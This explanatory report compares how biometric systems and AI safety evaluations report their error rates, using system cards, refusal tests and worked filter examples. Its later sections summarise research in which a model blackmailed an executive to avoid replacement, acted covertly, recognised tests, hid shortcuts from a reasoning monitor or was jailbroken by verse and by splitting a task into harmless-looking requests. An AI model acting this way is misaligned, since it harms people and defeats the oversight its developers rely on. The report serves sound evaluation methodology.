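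Idemia's 40% figure could mean that the miss rate fell from 1% to 0.6%, or from 0.1% to 0.06%. In 100,000 searches for enrolled people, the first change would prevent 400 misses and the second 40. The announcement doesn't mention that NIST sets the threshold in this test to give an FPIR of 0.3%, though an informed reader could find this out. It also calls the algorithm "top tier" for fairness in false positives but doesn't give the false positive rate for any group.

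Apple's figure applies to strangers. The company says the probability of a false match is higher for twins, similar-looking siblings and children under 13, and that a mask increases it further for these groups, but it doesn't say how much higher it is. A random person is also easier to tell apart from the owner than a thief of the same age, sex and ethnicity. In the Homeland Security study described earlier, the commercial algorithm's FMR rose about a hundredfold when strangers shared those traits. If the same were true of Face ID, which is unknown, the chance of a false match would be about one in 10,000.

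Face ID also allows five failed attempts before it requires a passcode, so one person's total chance of unlocking someone else's phone could be up to five in a million. Because the phone uses an infrared depth camera, NIST's results on ordinary photographs can neither confirm nor refute Apple's figure. Without an FNMR, a buyer can't tell how often the phone will reject its owner. Still, for someone worried about a stranger picking up their phone, an FMR with stated exceptions is much more informative than a percent-correct figure.

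### Legal duties to test and to report

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used its general power over unfair or deceptive business practices against both a user and a seller of face recognition. The user was the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, in a 2023 case. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the chain's system flagged customers as suspected shoplifters from 2012 to 2020, and staff confronted some of them and searched an 11-year-old girl. The FTC found that the system had produced thousands of false positives, with higher rates in stores serving mostly Black and Asian communities.

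The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had deployed face recognition without first testing its accuracy, had enrolled poor-quality images and had not monitored false positives. A settlement banned the company from using the technology for surveillance in its stores for five years. Rite Aid could not have rebutted these allegations with a good NIST score, because they concerned the company's own photographs, staff and stores.

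In December 2024, the FTC announced a case against the software company IntelliVision over its advertising. IntelliVision had claimed that its software was among the most accurate on the market, had "zero gender or racial bias" and had been trained on millions of faces. The FTC alleged that the company lacked evidence for the first two claims and had trained the software on images of only about 100,000 people.

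The settlement requires IntelliVision to support any claim about accuracy or performance across groups with competent and reliable testing. The company must document the test method, the number and source of the images and people, and any changes made to the images to simulate different angles or lighting. These records overlap with what ISO/IEC requires in a test report, but IntelliVision doesn't have to include them in its advertisements. The order binds only IntelliVision, although it shows other vendors what the FTC may expect.

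The European Union's AI Act imposes reporting duties in advance on systems it classes as high-risk. These include remote biometric identification, such as searching for passers-by in a police watchlist, but not systems whose only purpose is to verify that people are who they claim to be, such as phone unlocking.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, and developers to declare that level and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy. "When appropriate", they must also describe how the system performs for the specific people or groups on whom it is meant to be used.

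For face recognition, those circumstances should include lighting, the threshold and the size of the database. But neither article names FNIR or FPIR, requires a pair of error rates or sets a minimum. The words "when appropriate" also make it debatable when a developer must give results by group. The instructions go to the organisation using the system, so a vendor could comply and still advertise a ranking alone.

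Under the Act as passed in 2024, these duties would begin to apply on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed an amendment to delay them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as remote biometric identification. A vendor can rely on the later date only if the amendment is in force.

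## How AI safety evaluations report their results

AI developers publish many of their safety results in documents called system cards or model cards, usually when they release a model. Each developer chooses its own tests and format. Many tests concern refusals. Testers send the model some requests it should refuse and others it should answer, and count the mistakes of each kind. A border gate can make similar mistakes, by admitting an impostor or turning away a rightful traveller, so most of the biometric terms have a rough counterpart in these tests.

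| Biometric testing | AI safety evaluation | Where the comparison is loose |
|---|---|---|
| False match | The model helps with a harmful request | Testers have to judge what is harmful, and many harmful requests are deliberate attacks |
| False non-match | The model refuses a harmless request | Partial help falls between an answer and a refusal |
| Operating point | Classifier threshold, reasoning effort, number of attempts | Only the classifier has a score and a threshold |
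| Test conditions | Language, phrasing, length of conversation, tools | Users choose most of these, and an attacker can look for the worst |
| Failure to acquire | Failed or excluded runs | Some of these "failures" are safeguards working as intended |

### How close the counterparts are

Good records can show whether two photographs are of the same person. Whether a request to an AI model is harmful, however, depends on the developer's policy, and a grader, often another AI model, has to judge whether the answer gave real help. The same model gets a higher error rate when the grader is stricter.

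ISO/IEC standards exclude deliberate attacks from the false match rate, but AI safety tests include both plain harmful requests and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. Helping with a plain harmful request resembles a false match, while a successful jailbreak is more like fooling a face recognition gate with a mask. If a tester pools the two, the result depends on how many jailbreaks the test included.

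The closest match to a biometric threshold is the threshold of a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers for signs of misuse. When one of the biology classifiers on Claude Fable 5 fires, Anthropic sends the request to a less capable model. The classifiers also fire on some harmless requests, which Anthropic accepted because it thought misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

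Reasoning effort is the amount of computation a model uses before answering. Changing it is partly like switching to another algorithm, because the change may reduce both errors at once or make a harmful answer more useful.

The chance of getting at least one harmful answer rises with the number of attempts, much as the chance of a false match rises with the size of a face database. If a model helped with 5% of harmful requests and attempts were independent, someone who tried ten times would have about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure could be lower if the model fails only on a few kinds of request, or higher if the attacker learns from each refusal.

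Refusals in independent tests of Fable 5 are a good counterpart to failures to acquire. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that about 8% of tasks in its main index went to the fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8. It published scores that combined both models' answers. Another tester, Vals AI, published two sets of scores, one that included the fallback answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure.

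The choice can matter a lot. Say 80 of 1,000 tasks go to the fallback model, which gets half of them right, while Fable 5 gets 80% of the other 920 right:

| Treatment of the 80 tasks | Score |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 80.0% |
| Count the fallback answers | 77.6% |
| Count them as failures | 73.6% |

A buyer of the product would want the blended score, since customers get the fallback answers too. To learn what the underlying model can do, a researcher would need a test without the safeguards.

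Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), estimated that the safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions on average. Nearly all sessions are presumably harmless, so the false alarm rate per session can't be much above 5%. The figure doesn't measure how many harmful requests get through. Vals AI also found a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions, so a biologist's experience could be very different from the average across all users.

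### Anthropic's paired error rates

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes both errors, with margins. The two products are one model with different safeguards. (Anthropic replaced them with version 5.2 in November, as it announced in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).) The company tested harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages, along with harmless requests on the same sensitive subjects. It reports the share of harmful requests the model handled safely, which the table below converts into an error rate:

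| Model | API: harmful answered | API: harmless refused | Claude.ai: harmful answered | Claude.ai: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% (± 0.73) | 0% | 0.47% (± 0.08) | 0.34% (± 0.06) |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% (± 0.16) | 0.09% (± 0.02) | 1.46% (± 0.14) | 0.47% (± 0.08) |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% (± 0.15) | 0.59% (± 0.05) | 0.80% (± 0.07) | 1.54% (± 0.10) |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% (± 0.21) | 0.01% (± 0.01) | 0.46% (± 0.07) | 0.59% (± 0.08) |

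Anthropic tested the API, which other companies use to build products on the model, without a system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, has a system prompt that includes safety instructions. Adding this prompt cut Fable 5.1's harmful answers by a factor of 11 and raised its refusals of harmless requests from zero to about 1 in 300. All four models changed in the same direction, as they would under a stricter threshold.

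The ranking also changes. Fable 5.1 gave the most harmful answers of the four on the API but tied with Fable 5 for the fewest on Claude.ai. So a company that builds its own product on the API can't rely on the 99.53% safe-response rate from Claude.ai. It would have to write its own system prompt and test the result.

Strict grading accounts for some of the API failures. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 came from requests about illegal drugs. In one case, the model declined to name an injection dose, then described how to make an injection safer. Many such answers discouraged drug use, but Anthropic counted them as failures because they gave procedural detail.

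The table pools all seven languages, which can hide a low rate in one of them. If the test had equal numbers of prompts in each language, a safe-response rate of 94.67% could mean 96% in six languages and under 87% in the seventh. The card has separate results for some policy areas, and these vary widely. On the API, Fable 5.1 gave unsafe answers to 0.10% of harmful requests about child safety, 0.70% of risky requests about suicide and self-harm, and 4.31% of those about disordered eating.

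Conversation length matters even more. For suicide and self-harm, the results for Fable 5.1 were:

| Test | API | Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Single request: safe response | 99.30% (± 0.34) | 100% |
| Long conversation: appropriate throughout | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) |

In the long conversations, another Claude model played a user whose persona, goals and tactics were written by Anthropic's policy experts. Fable 5.1 had to respond appropriately at every turn, under a rubric specific to the subject. Some failures were subtle, such as acknowledging that self-harm can bring relief while discouraging it. The drop from 99.30% to 60% therefore reflects a different standard as well as a longer conversation. Even so, someone who saw only the single-request figure would badly misjudge how the model handles a long conversation with a distressed person.

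The margins help readers interpret these scores. If ± 14 points is an ordinary 95% interval, the test had only about 47 conversations. Mythos 5 scored 54% (± 14), so the apparent improvement of six points is well within the margin of error, and Anthropic calls the two models comparable. But the table gives no margin for results of exactly 0% or 100%, such as Fable 5's 100% in the long conversations on Claude.ai. If that test had 50 conversations, then by the Rule of 3, the true failure rate could still be as high as 6%.

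### Attempts and failed runs in Anthropic's security tests

Anthropic gives more detail about repeated attempts in its security tests. One test measures how well safeguards resist an AI attacker that seeks help with tasks such as building ransomware. The attacker can make up to 400 calls, and after a block it can return to an earlier point and try something else. For this version of the test, Anthropic ran each model eight times, removed two tasks that no longer worked in its test environment and added seven new ones. It disclosed these changes and reran the test on the earlier models, so readers can compare the results fairly.

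Another test measures how often a model can turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Each model made five attempts from each of 50 types of crash, or 250 in total. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 (98.0%), Mythos 5 in 221 (88.4%) and Opus 5 in 131 (52.4%). The attacks ran without some of the browser's normal defences, so 98% is not the success rate against a real user's browser.

Outside testers at Trajectory Labs also tried to defeat Fable 5.1's safeguards. They spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without getting a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, they did get one with help from a weaker model. They had split the task into requests that looked harmless, so Fable 5.1 never received the overall goal. A test that scores each request separately would count all of those answers as correct.

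Gray Swan's automated attacker tried to extract useful information for 100 harmful queries and 100 dual-use queries, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. It succeeded on two of the dual-use queries and none of the harmful ones. By the Rule of 3, the true success rate on similar harmful queries could still be as high as about 3%, and a different attacker might do better.

Anthropic ran the refusal tests described earlier without safeguards that it uses in production, such as real-time monitoring. In this respect, the tests resemble technology evaluations in biometrics. With these safeguards, the complete product may let fewer harmful requests through and refuse more harmless ones.

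Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, shows why both error rates need to be reported. When the model acted as an agent, carrying out tasks with software tools, it helped with harmless and dual-use security work at the highest rate of any model tested and refused malicious requests at the lowest rate. The first result looks favorable alone and the second unfavorable, but both could simply reflect a more lenient operating point.

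### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's evaluations hub defines a metric for avoiding each error. An answer is "not_unsafe" if it doesn't break OpenAI's policy, and "not_overrefuse" if it complies with a harmless request. An automatic grader scores both. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI reported a "Pareto improvement" over GPT-5.6 Sol on difficult requests, meaning that Astra reduced one error without increasing the other. That is the right kind of claim for comparing two models, but readers need both rates for each model to know how large the improvement is.

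A more quotable figure covers only one kind of error, complying with harmful requests. On a set of jailbreaks that asked for forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, according to OpenAI. The share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%. A model that refused everything would score 100% on this test. To find out whether Astra also refuses more legitimate requests from security professionals, a tester would need to send both models harmless requests about the same subjects. The Pareto improvement doesn't answer this question, because OpenAI measured it on other prompts.

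OpenAI has published results by language for some of its systems. Its *Technical Report* (2025) on two safety classifiers, for example, has a section on multilingual performance.

Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added an unusually direct caution that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. It told readers to weigh the results alongside the remaining failures, the limits of its monitoring and signs that the model recognised when it was being tested. OpenAI also clarified which of its alignment tests it had built after training, a detail comparable to ISO/IEC's rule on keeping people whose data was used in development out of the test crew.

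Google reports many of its safety results as changes from an earlier model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, a model card from August 2026, lists a change of +1.17 percentage points from Gemini 3.6 Flash on an automated test of text safety, where lower is better. The card describes the two models as performing similarly, with low rates of unjustified refusal. But without the starting rate, readers can't tell how much the change matters. A rise from 0.5% to 1.67% would more than triple the failure rate, while a rise from 20% to 21.17% would hardly matter. Idemia's claim to have cut its errors by 40% had the same problem. The card also gives no margin of error for the figure, so readers can't tell whether the change is more than noise.

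The Flash card has one combined entry for safety in multiple languages. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* uses the same relative format, and Google notes that its figures come from automated tests, not from human evaluators or red teams (people who try to break a system's safeguards).

Google also writes a longer report for its most capable models. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) separates tests of how much harmful activity the safeguards cover from tests of how well they withstand attacks, which avoids mixing ordinary failures with jailbreaks. It also has a section on whether the model recognised tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and whether it deliberately underperformed.

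A safety figure can improve for the wrong reason. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have recorded a large improvement.

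### AILuminate's grades

Developers choose their own prompts, so a reader can't compare Anthropic's 5.33% with a figure from OpenAI or Google. AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, addresses this by giving every model the same kind of test. Version 1.0 (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, 2025) covers 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation and self-harm. MLCommons keeps a large set of the prompts secret so that developers can't train on them.

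An automatic evaluator decides which answers violate the rules. MLCommons then compares the model's share of violating answers with that of a reference based on smaller, openly available models:

| Grade | Share of violating answers |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference rate |
| Good | Between half and 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate |
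| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate |

In its first English results, MLCommons graded GPT-4o "Good" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "Very Good". It also grades models on each hazard and tests each language separately, starting with English and French.

The grades are easy to understand but coarse. If the reference rate were 1%, models with rates of 0.6% and 1.4% would both be "Good", although the second gives more than twice as many violating answers as the first. Two models on either side of a boundary could get different grades because of a few answers.

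AILuminate also measures only one of the two errors. A refusal never violates the rules, so a model that refused every request would be graded "Excellent". The benchmark's prompts are single requests, so a grade doesn't measure how a model behaves in a long conversation or under repeated attack.

### Hallucination rates and the willingness to guess

A model that doesn't know a fact can guess or decline to answer. A model that guesses more often gives more right answers and more wrong ones, so its willingness to guess works like a threshold. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 declined factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. It scored slightly lower than Mythos 5 on a measure that takes both into account, but the difference was within the margin of error.

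Artificial Analysis reports two figures for its AA-Omniscience test. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The "hallucination rate" covers only the questions it did not answer correctly:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (all questions − correct answers)

*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reports a hallucination rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum reasoning effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reports rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. If two models each answered 500 of 1,000 questions correctly, a rate of 59% would mean 295 wrong answers among the other 500, and a rate of 4% would mean 20.

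The hallucination rate can mislead without the accuracy figure. A model that declines every question has a rate of zero but is useless. The rate also covers only the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, so a more accurate model can have a higher rate and still make fewer mistakes. On 1,000 questions, a model with 80% accuracy and a 59% hallucination rate gives 118 wrong answers, while a model with 30% accuracy and a 20% rate gives 140.

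The best setting depends on the use. Someone brainstorming quiz questions can easily check a wrong guess, while a pharmacist may prefer a model that declines whenever it is unsure. Each published pair of figures describes a model at one setting, and asking the model to answer only when certain might change both figures.

### Time horizons at 50% success

Safety testers also measure dangerous capabilities, where success is the worrying outcome. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a "time horizon" to summarise how well they carry out long tasks. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has the model try the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to how long the tasks take people. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

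*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) puts the longest time horizon of public models at 27 hours, measured on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and is now doubling about every 3.6 months.

The 50% level is a choice, and a user who needs reliable work would choose a higher one. METR's curve can be written as

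chance of success = 1 ÷ [1 + (t ÷ h)^b]

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of 59 minutes at 50% success and about 15 minutes at 80%, which corresponds to a b of about 1. If the same slope applied to a model with a 27-hour horizon, the horizons would be:

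| Chance of success | Length of task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 6 hours 45 minutes |
| 95% | 1 hour 25 minutes |
| 99% | 16 minutes |

The newest models may have a different slope, and the figures for 95% and 99% depend heavily on the shape of the curve. But the example shows that a headline figure of 27 hours can be much longer than the tasks a company could safely delegate without checking the results. For an attacker who can try many times and needs only one success, a 50% success rate may be more than enough.

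### Changing the language, the wording or the apparent stakes

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 indicate that safety results can change a great deal with the test conditions, so a single average may not be enough.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a joint test by government bodies from several countries, led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute. The teams tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu, using more than 6,000 translated prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. The strength of the safeguards varied by language and type of harm, and so did the reliability of the AI grader when the teams compared it with human reviewers. A difference in results between two languages can therefore come partly from the grader, much as faulty records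 can distort a face-recognition error rate.

The wording of a request can change how often models answer unsafely, even when its meaning and language stay the same. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of 25 models on 1,200 harmful MLCommons prompts, each given in its original prose and in verse written by an AI model. The average share of unsafe answers rose from about 8% for prose to 43% for verse. Few people ask for dangerous information in verse, so the 43% figure does not estimate everyday risk. It does show that a low failure rate on plain prompts gives little assurance about an attacker who tries unusual ones.

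Models can also behave differently when they think they are being tested, a problem with no close parallel in face recognition. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave Claude Opus 4 control of a fictional company's email account, where it found that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. They told it to consider, before acting, whether the situation was a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was a test.

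The team did not assign these conclusions at random, so something else about the runs could account for part of the difference. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, for example by hiding information from its users, and the rate of covert actions across 26 evaluations fell from 13% to 0.4%. The trained model also mentioned more often in its reasoning that it might be in a test. Covert actions became less common when they increased this awareness in the reasoning and more common when they reduced it. They could not rule out that the trained model's greater awareness explained part of the improvement.

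Models are fairly good at recognising tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) measured how well models could tell tests from real use across 1,000 prompts and transcripts. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a human baseline and 0.5 for guessing. A safety result measured on an obvious test may therefore be too favourable, and running more prompts of the same kind would not correct it.

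### Guidance on reporting

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out the basic statistics for reporting AI test results. He treats the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger set of possible questions. For results that are simply right or wrong, the standard error of a score p on n independent questions is

standard error = √[p × (1 − p) ÷ n]

and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side. If questions come in related groups, such as several about one passage of text, the tester has to calculate the error by group. Miller found that this can make the standard error more than three times as large.

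If the Firefox test's 250 trials were independent, its score of 98.0% would have a margin of error of about 1.7 points. But the five failures could all have come from one of the 50 types of crash. The test would then be more like 50 trials with one failure, and the margin would be about 3.9 points. The same problem arises when one person fails all ten attempts at a face-recognition gate.

Miller also recommends comparing two models question by question instead of by overall score. Hard questions tend to lower both models' scores, so the difference between them is often less noisy than either score alone. If a question allows several attempts, averaging them removes some of the randomness in the model's answers, but only adding questions reduces the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

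STREAM is a standard for reporting tests of dangerous AI capabilities, initially chemical and biological ones. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote it after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society, and published it as *STREAM (ChemBio)*. Under STREAM, a report should explain how the test relates to a real threat, how the testers built and graded it, and how hard they tried to bring out the model's full ability. It should also give the model's results with their uncertainty and the results of human or other baselines, and explain how the developer reached its conclusion. A three-page template helps developers include this information.

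In safety reports, the link between a result and a decision is often the hardest part to find. Mowshowitz (2026) makes this complaint about Anthropic's biology tests in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants told Anthropic they could not have completed a task involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached its higher risk threshold. Mowshowitz agreed but wanted to know what result would have changed the decision.

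NIST has also drafted guidance for AI testers, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (AI 800-2, 2026), which covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. Its recommendations include measuring uncertainty, sharing enough detail for others to interpret the results, and limiting claims to what the test supports. Like ISO/IEC 19795, it is voluntary and sets no pass mark. Its scope is automated benchmarks, so it does not directly cover much of the evidence in system cards, such as attacks by human testers or studies of how much a model helps a novice.

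## Whether AI safety evaluations should report results the same way

Suppose a company puts a safety filter in front of its AI model. The filter scores each prompt for how likely it is to be harmful and blocks any prompt that scores 0.5 or more. The company tests it on 1,000 harmful prompts and 9,000 harmless ones. The filter lets through 100 of the harmful prompts and blocks 100 of the harmless ones. It is right on 9,800 of the 10,000 prompts, so the company advertises it as 98% accurate.

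The filter made 100 errors of each kind, but it missed 10% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged only about 1.1% of harmless ones. The 10% is also an average over two languages. The filter missed 54 of the 900 harmful prompts in English (6%) and 46 of the 100 in a second language (46%).

In use, harmful prompts are much rarer than they were in the test. Say the service gets 10 million prompts a day, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful. If the prompts otherwise resemble those in the test, the filter catches 900 harmful prompts a day, misses 100 and wrongly flags about 111,000 harmless ones. Fewer than 1% of the prompts it flags are harmful. Its accuracy nevertheless rises to 98.9%, and would be 99.99% if it flagged nothing.

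### The report a biometric tester would write

A careful biometric tester would start with the circumstances of the test:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | The filter alone, without the model's own refusals or any human review |
| Type of test | Technology evaluation on stored prompts, each submitted once |
| Harmful prompts | 900 in English and 100 in the second language, all plainly worded single requests |
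| Harmless prompts | 9,000, all in English |
| Labels | Two reviewers labelled each prompt, and a third settled the 3% on which they disagreed |
| Failures | None; the filter returned a score for every prompt |
| Threshold | 0.5, the setting recommended for use |
| Not tested | Attempts to evade the filter, long conversations, harmless prompts in the second language |

The results would follow, for several thresholds, with 95% margins in percentage points:

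| Threshold | Harmful English prompts missed | Harmful second-language prompts missed | Harmless English prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2% (± 0.9) | 25% (± 8.5) | 5% (± 0.5) |
| 0.5 | 6% (± 1.6) | 46% (± 9.8) | 1.1% (± 0.2) |
| 0.8 | 15% (± 2.3) | 70% (± 9.0) | 0.1% (± 0.07) |

ISO/IEC 19795-1 doesn't require a report to include the margins or the separate rates for each language. The extra detail is useful here because it shows that none of the three thresholds makes the filter safe in the second language. At 0.3, the filter would wrongly flag half a million prompts a day and still miss a quarter of the harmful ones in that language. The company could set a lower threshold for that language alone, but it doesn't know how many harmless prompts this would block, because it never tested harmless prompts in that language.

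### The case for adoption

AI researchers have argued for reports like this since at least 2018. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the short documents that gave today's model cards their name. They pointed out that makers of electronic parts publish datasheets showing how their parts perform under different test conditions, while machine learning had neither standard stress tests nor a standard format for reporting them. Their cards would break results down by group of people, instrument (such as the type of camera) and environment (such as lighting). The cards would also give decision thresholds and confidence intervals, and an online version would ideally let readers adjust the threshold with a slider.

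One of their two sample cards describes a classifier that scores online comments for toxicity, similar to the invented filter. The card breaks results down by word, which shows that the first version performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian" and that a later version treated the terms more equally. But the card measures performance with a variant of the area under the curve (AUC), which doesn't depend on a threshold, so a website owner couldn't use it to work out how many harmless comments the classifier would flag at a particular setting. The other sample card, for software that detects smiles, gives both error rates at a stated threshold.

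Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) make a broader case against averages in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*. An average score depends on what is in the test, and it also gives every task a weight, often without anyone having chosen it. In BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks, a simple average counts understanding of sports as much as reasoning about causes. In one of their examples, from breast cancer screening, an AI system did better overall than six radiologists but missed several cancers that all six had found. A hospital that saw only the overall result might have replaced its radiologists, when using both would have been better.

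Burnell and colleagues want developers to break results down by any feature likely to affect performance, to explain how they calculated any averages, and to publish the result for every test item. They cite an earlier finding that only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results.

The argument closest to NIST's practice comes from research on privacy. A membership inference attack tries to work out whether a particular record, such as a patient's file, was in a model's training data. Researchers had usually scored these attacks by percent correct on an even mix of records that were and weren't in the data. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, compare two imaginary attacks to show the flaw in this measure. One is always right about a known 0.1% of people and guesses at random about everyone else. The other is right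 50.05% of the time about anybody. Both are 50.05% correct overall, but only the first can reliably tell whether any particular person's record was in the data.

The same thing happened with a real attack. It was 60% correct on an even mix of records that had and had not been in the training data, but when Carlini and colleagues held its false positive rate to 0.1%, it identified none of the training records. They recommend reporting the true positive rate at a low, fixed false positive rate, along with the full ROC curve on logarithmic axes. NIST compares face-recognition algorithms in essentially the same way.

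Safety filters need low false positive rates too, because almost all the prompts they receive are harmless. If the company in the example can tolerate flagging only 0.1% of harmless prompts, it has to use the threshold of 0.8, where the filter misses 205 of the 1,000 harmful ones. "Misses 20.5% of harmful prompts at a false positive rate of 0.1%" is a more useful summary for this company than "98% accurate".

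More recent papers make similar arguments. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) recommends learning from safety testing in transport, aerospace and pharmaceuticals, and says that metrics must apply to real-world performance. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that traces each published score to the exact test behind it. For example, it traces a score of 0.994 that one organisation reported for GPT-5 on "MATH" to one part of a particular version of that benchmark.

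This case rests mostly on reasoning and examples. Mitchell and colleagues left the question of how people interpret and use model cards to future research, so their paper is not evidence that more detailed reports lead to better decisions.

### No agreed list of conditions

Face recognition testers know to consider lighting, pose and the age of the photograph. AI testers have no agreed list of which differences between prompts matter, and prompts can differ in language, wording, subject, length and many other ways. Barocas, Krones and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, point out that how a tester breaks down results can change both the results and the conclusions people draw from them.

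Even taking an average involves a choice. The filter's miss rate is 10% if every prompt counts equally, but 26% if the two languages count equally. *Rigor in AI* (2025) gives a similar example of product recommendation systems, where averaging over ratings, users or products can change which system appears best.

Barocas and colleagues conclude that testers should document these choices better, and biometric standards take the same approach. Even without a complete list of conditions, ISO/IEC required testers to plan how they would handle each one. AI developers could do the same now, starting with language, conversation length and number of attempts.

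A developer may well choose the conditions that make its model look good. Naming the conditions before the test makes this harder. Publishing the result for every item, as Burnell and colleagues suggest, also lets outsiders group the results differently.

A longer list of conditions also leaves fewer prompts for each combination. If the company divided its 1,000 harmful prompts among 12 languages and 16 subjects, each of the 192 groups would have about five. A filter that caught all five could still have a true miss rate of up to 45%, at 95% confidence. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that small groups can produce false patterns, and recommend using larger and more varied tests, choosing features in advance and correcting for multiple comparisons.

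A small test can still detect a large difference. With only 100 prompts in the second language, the margin on the 46% miss rate is almost 10 points, but even the bottom of that range is several times the English rate. To detect smaller differences, the company needs a larger test. By the Rule of 30, measuring a miss rate of about 6% to within 30% takes 500 harmful prompts per language. The prompts can't all be slight variations on a few originals, but collecting them is still easier than recruiting 500 volunteers.

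Reporting only the overall figure doesn't solve the problem of small groups. The filter's overall miss rate of 10% has a margin of error of less than two points, but it is far from the miss rate for people who use the second language.

### When people dispute the correct answer

Whether a prompt or an answer is harmful is often a matter of judgement, unlike the identity of a face. In the example, reviewers disagreed about 300 of the 10,000 prompts, more than the 200 the filter got wrong. If 50 of the 100 wrongly flagged prompts were among the disputed ones and the company counted them as harmful, the false alarm rate would fall from 1.1% to 0.6%.

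The company could report both figures so that readers know how much of the result depends on where it sets the cutoff. In STREAM, the reporting standard for tests of dangerous capabilities, McCaslin and colleagues similarly ask developers to state how often human graders agreed and whether anyone compared an automatic grader with human graders.

An automatic grader makes two kinds of error, much as a face-recognition system does. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the formula for their effect, which for unsafe answers can be written as

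measured rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

where sensitivity is the share of unsafe answers the grader identifies and specificity is the share of safe answers it correctly passes. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers 1% of the time, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%. The measured rate is 0.9% + 1.98%, or 2.88%, almost three times the true rate. Most of the answers the grader marks as unsafe are in fact safe.

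If the tester knows both of the grader's error rates, they can reverse the calculation:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

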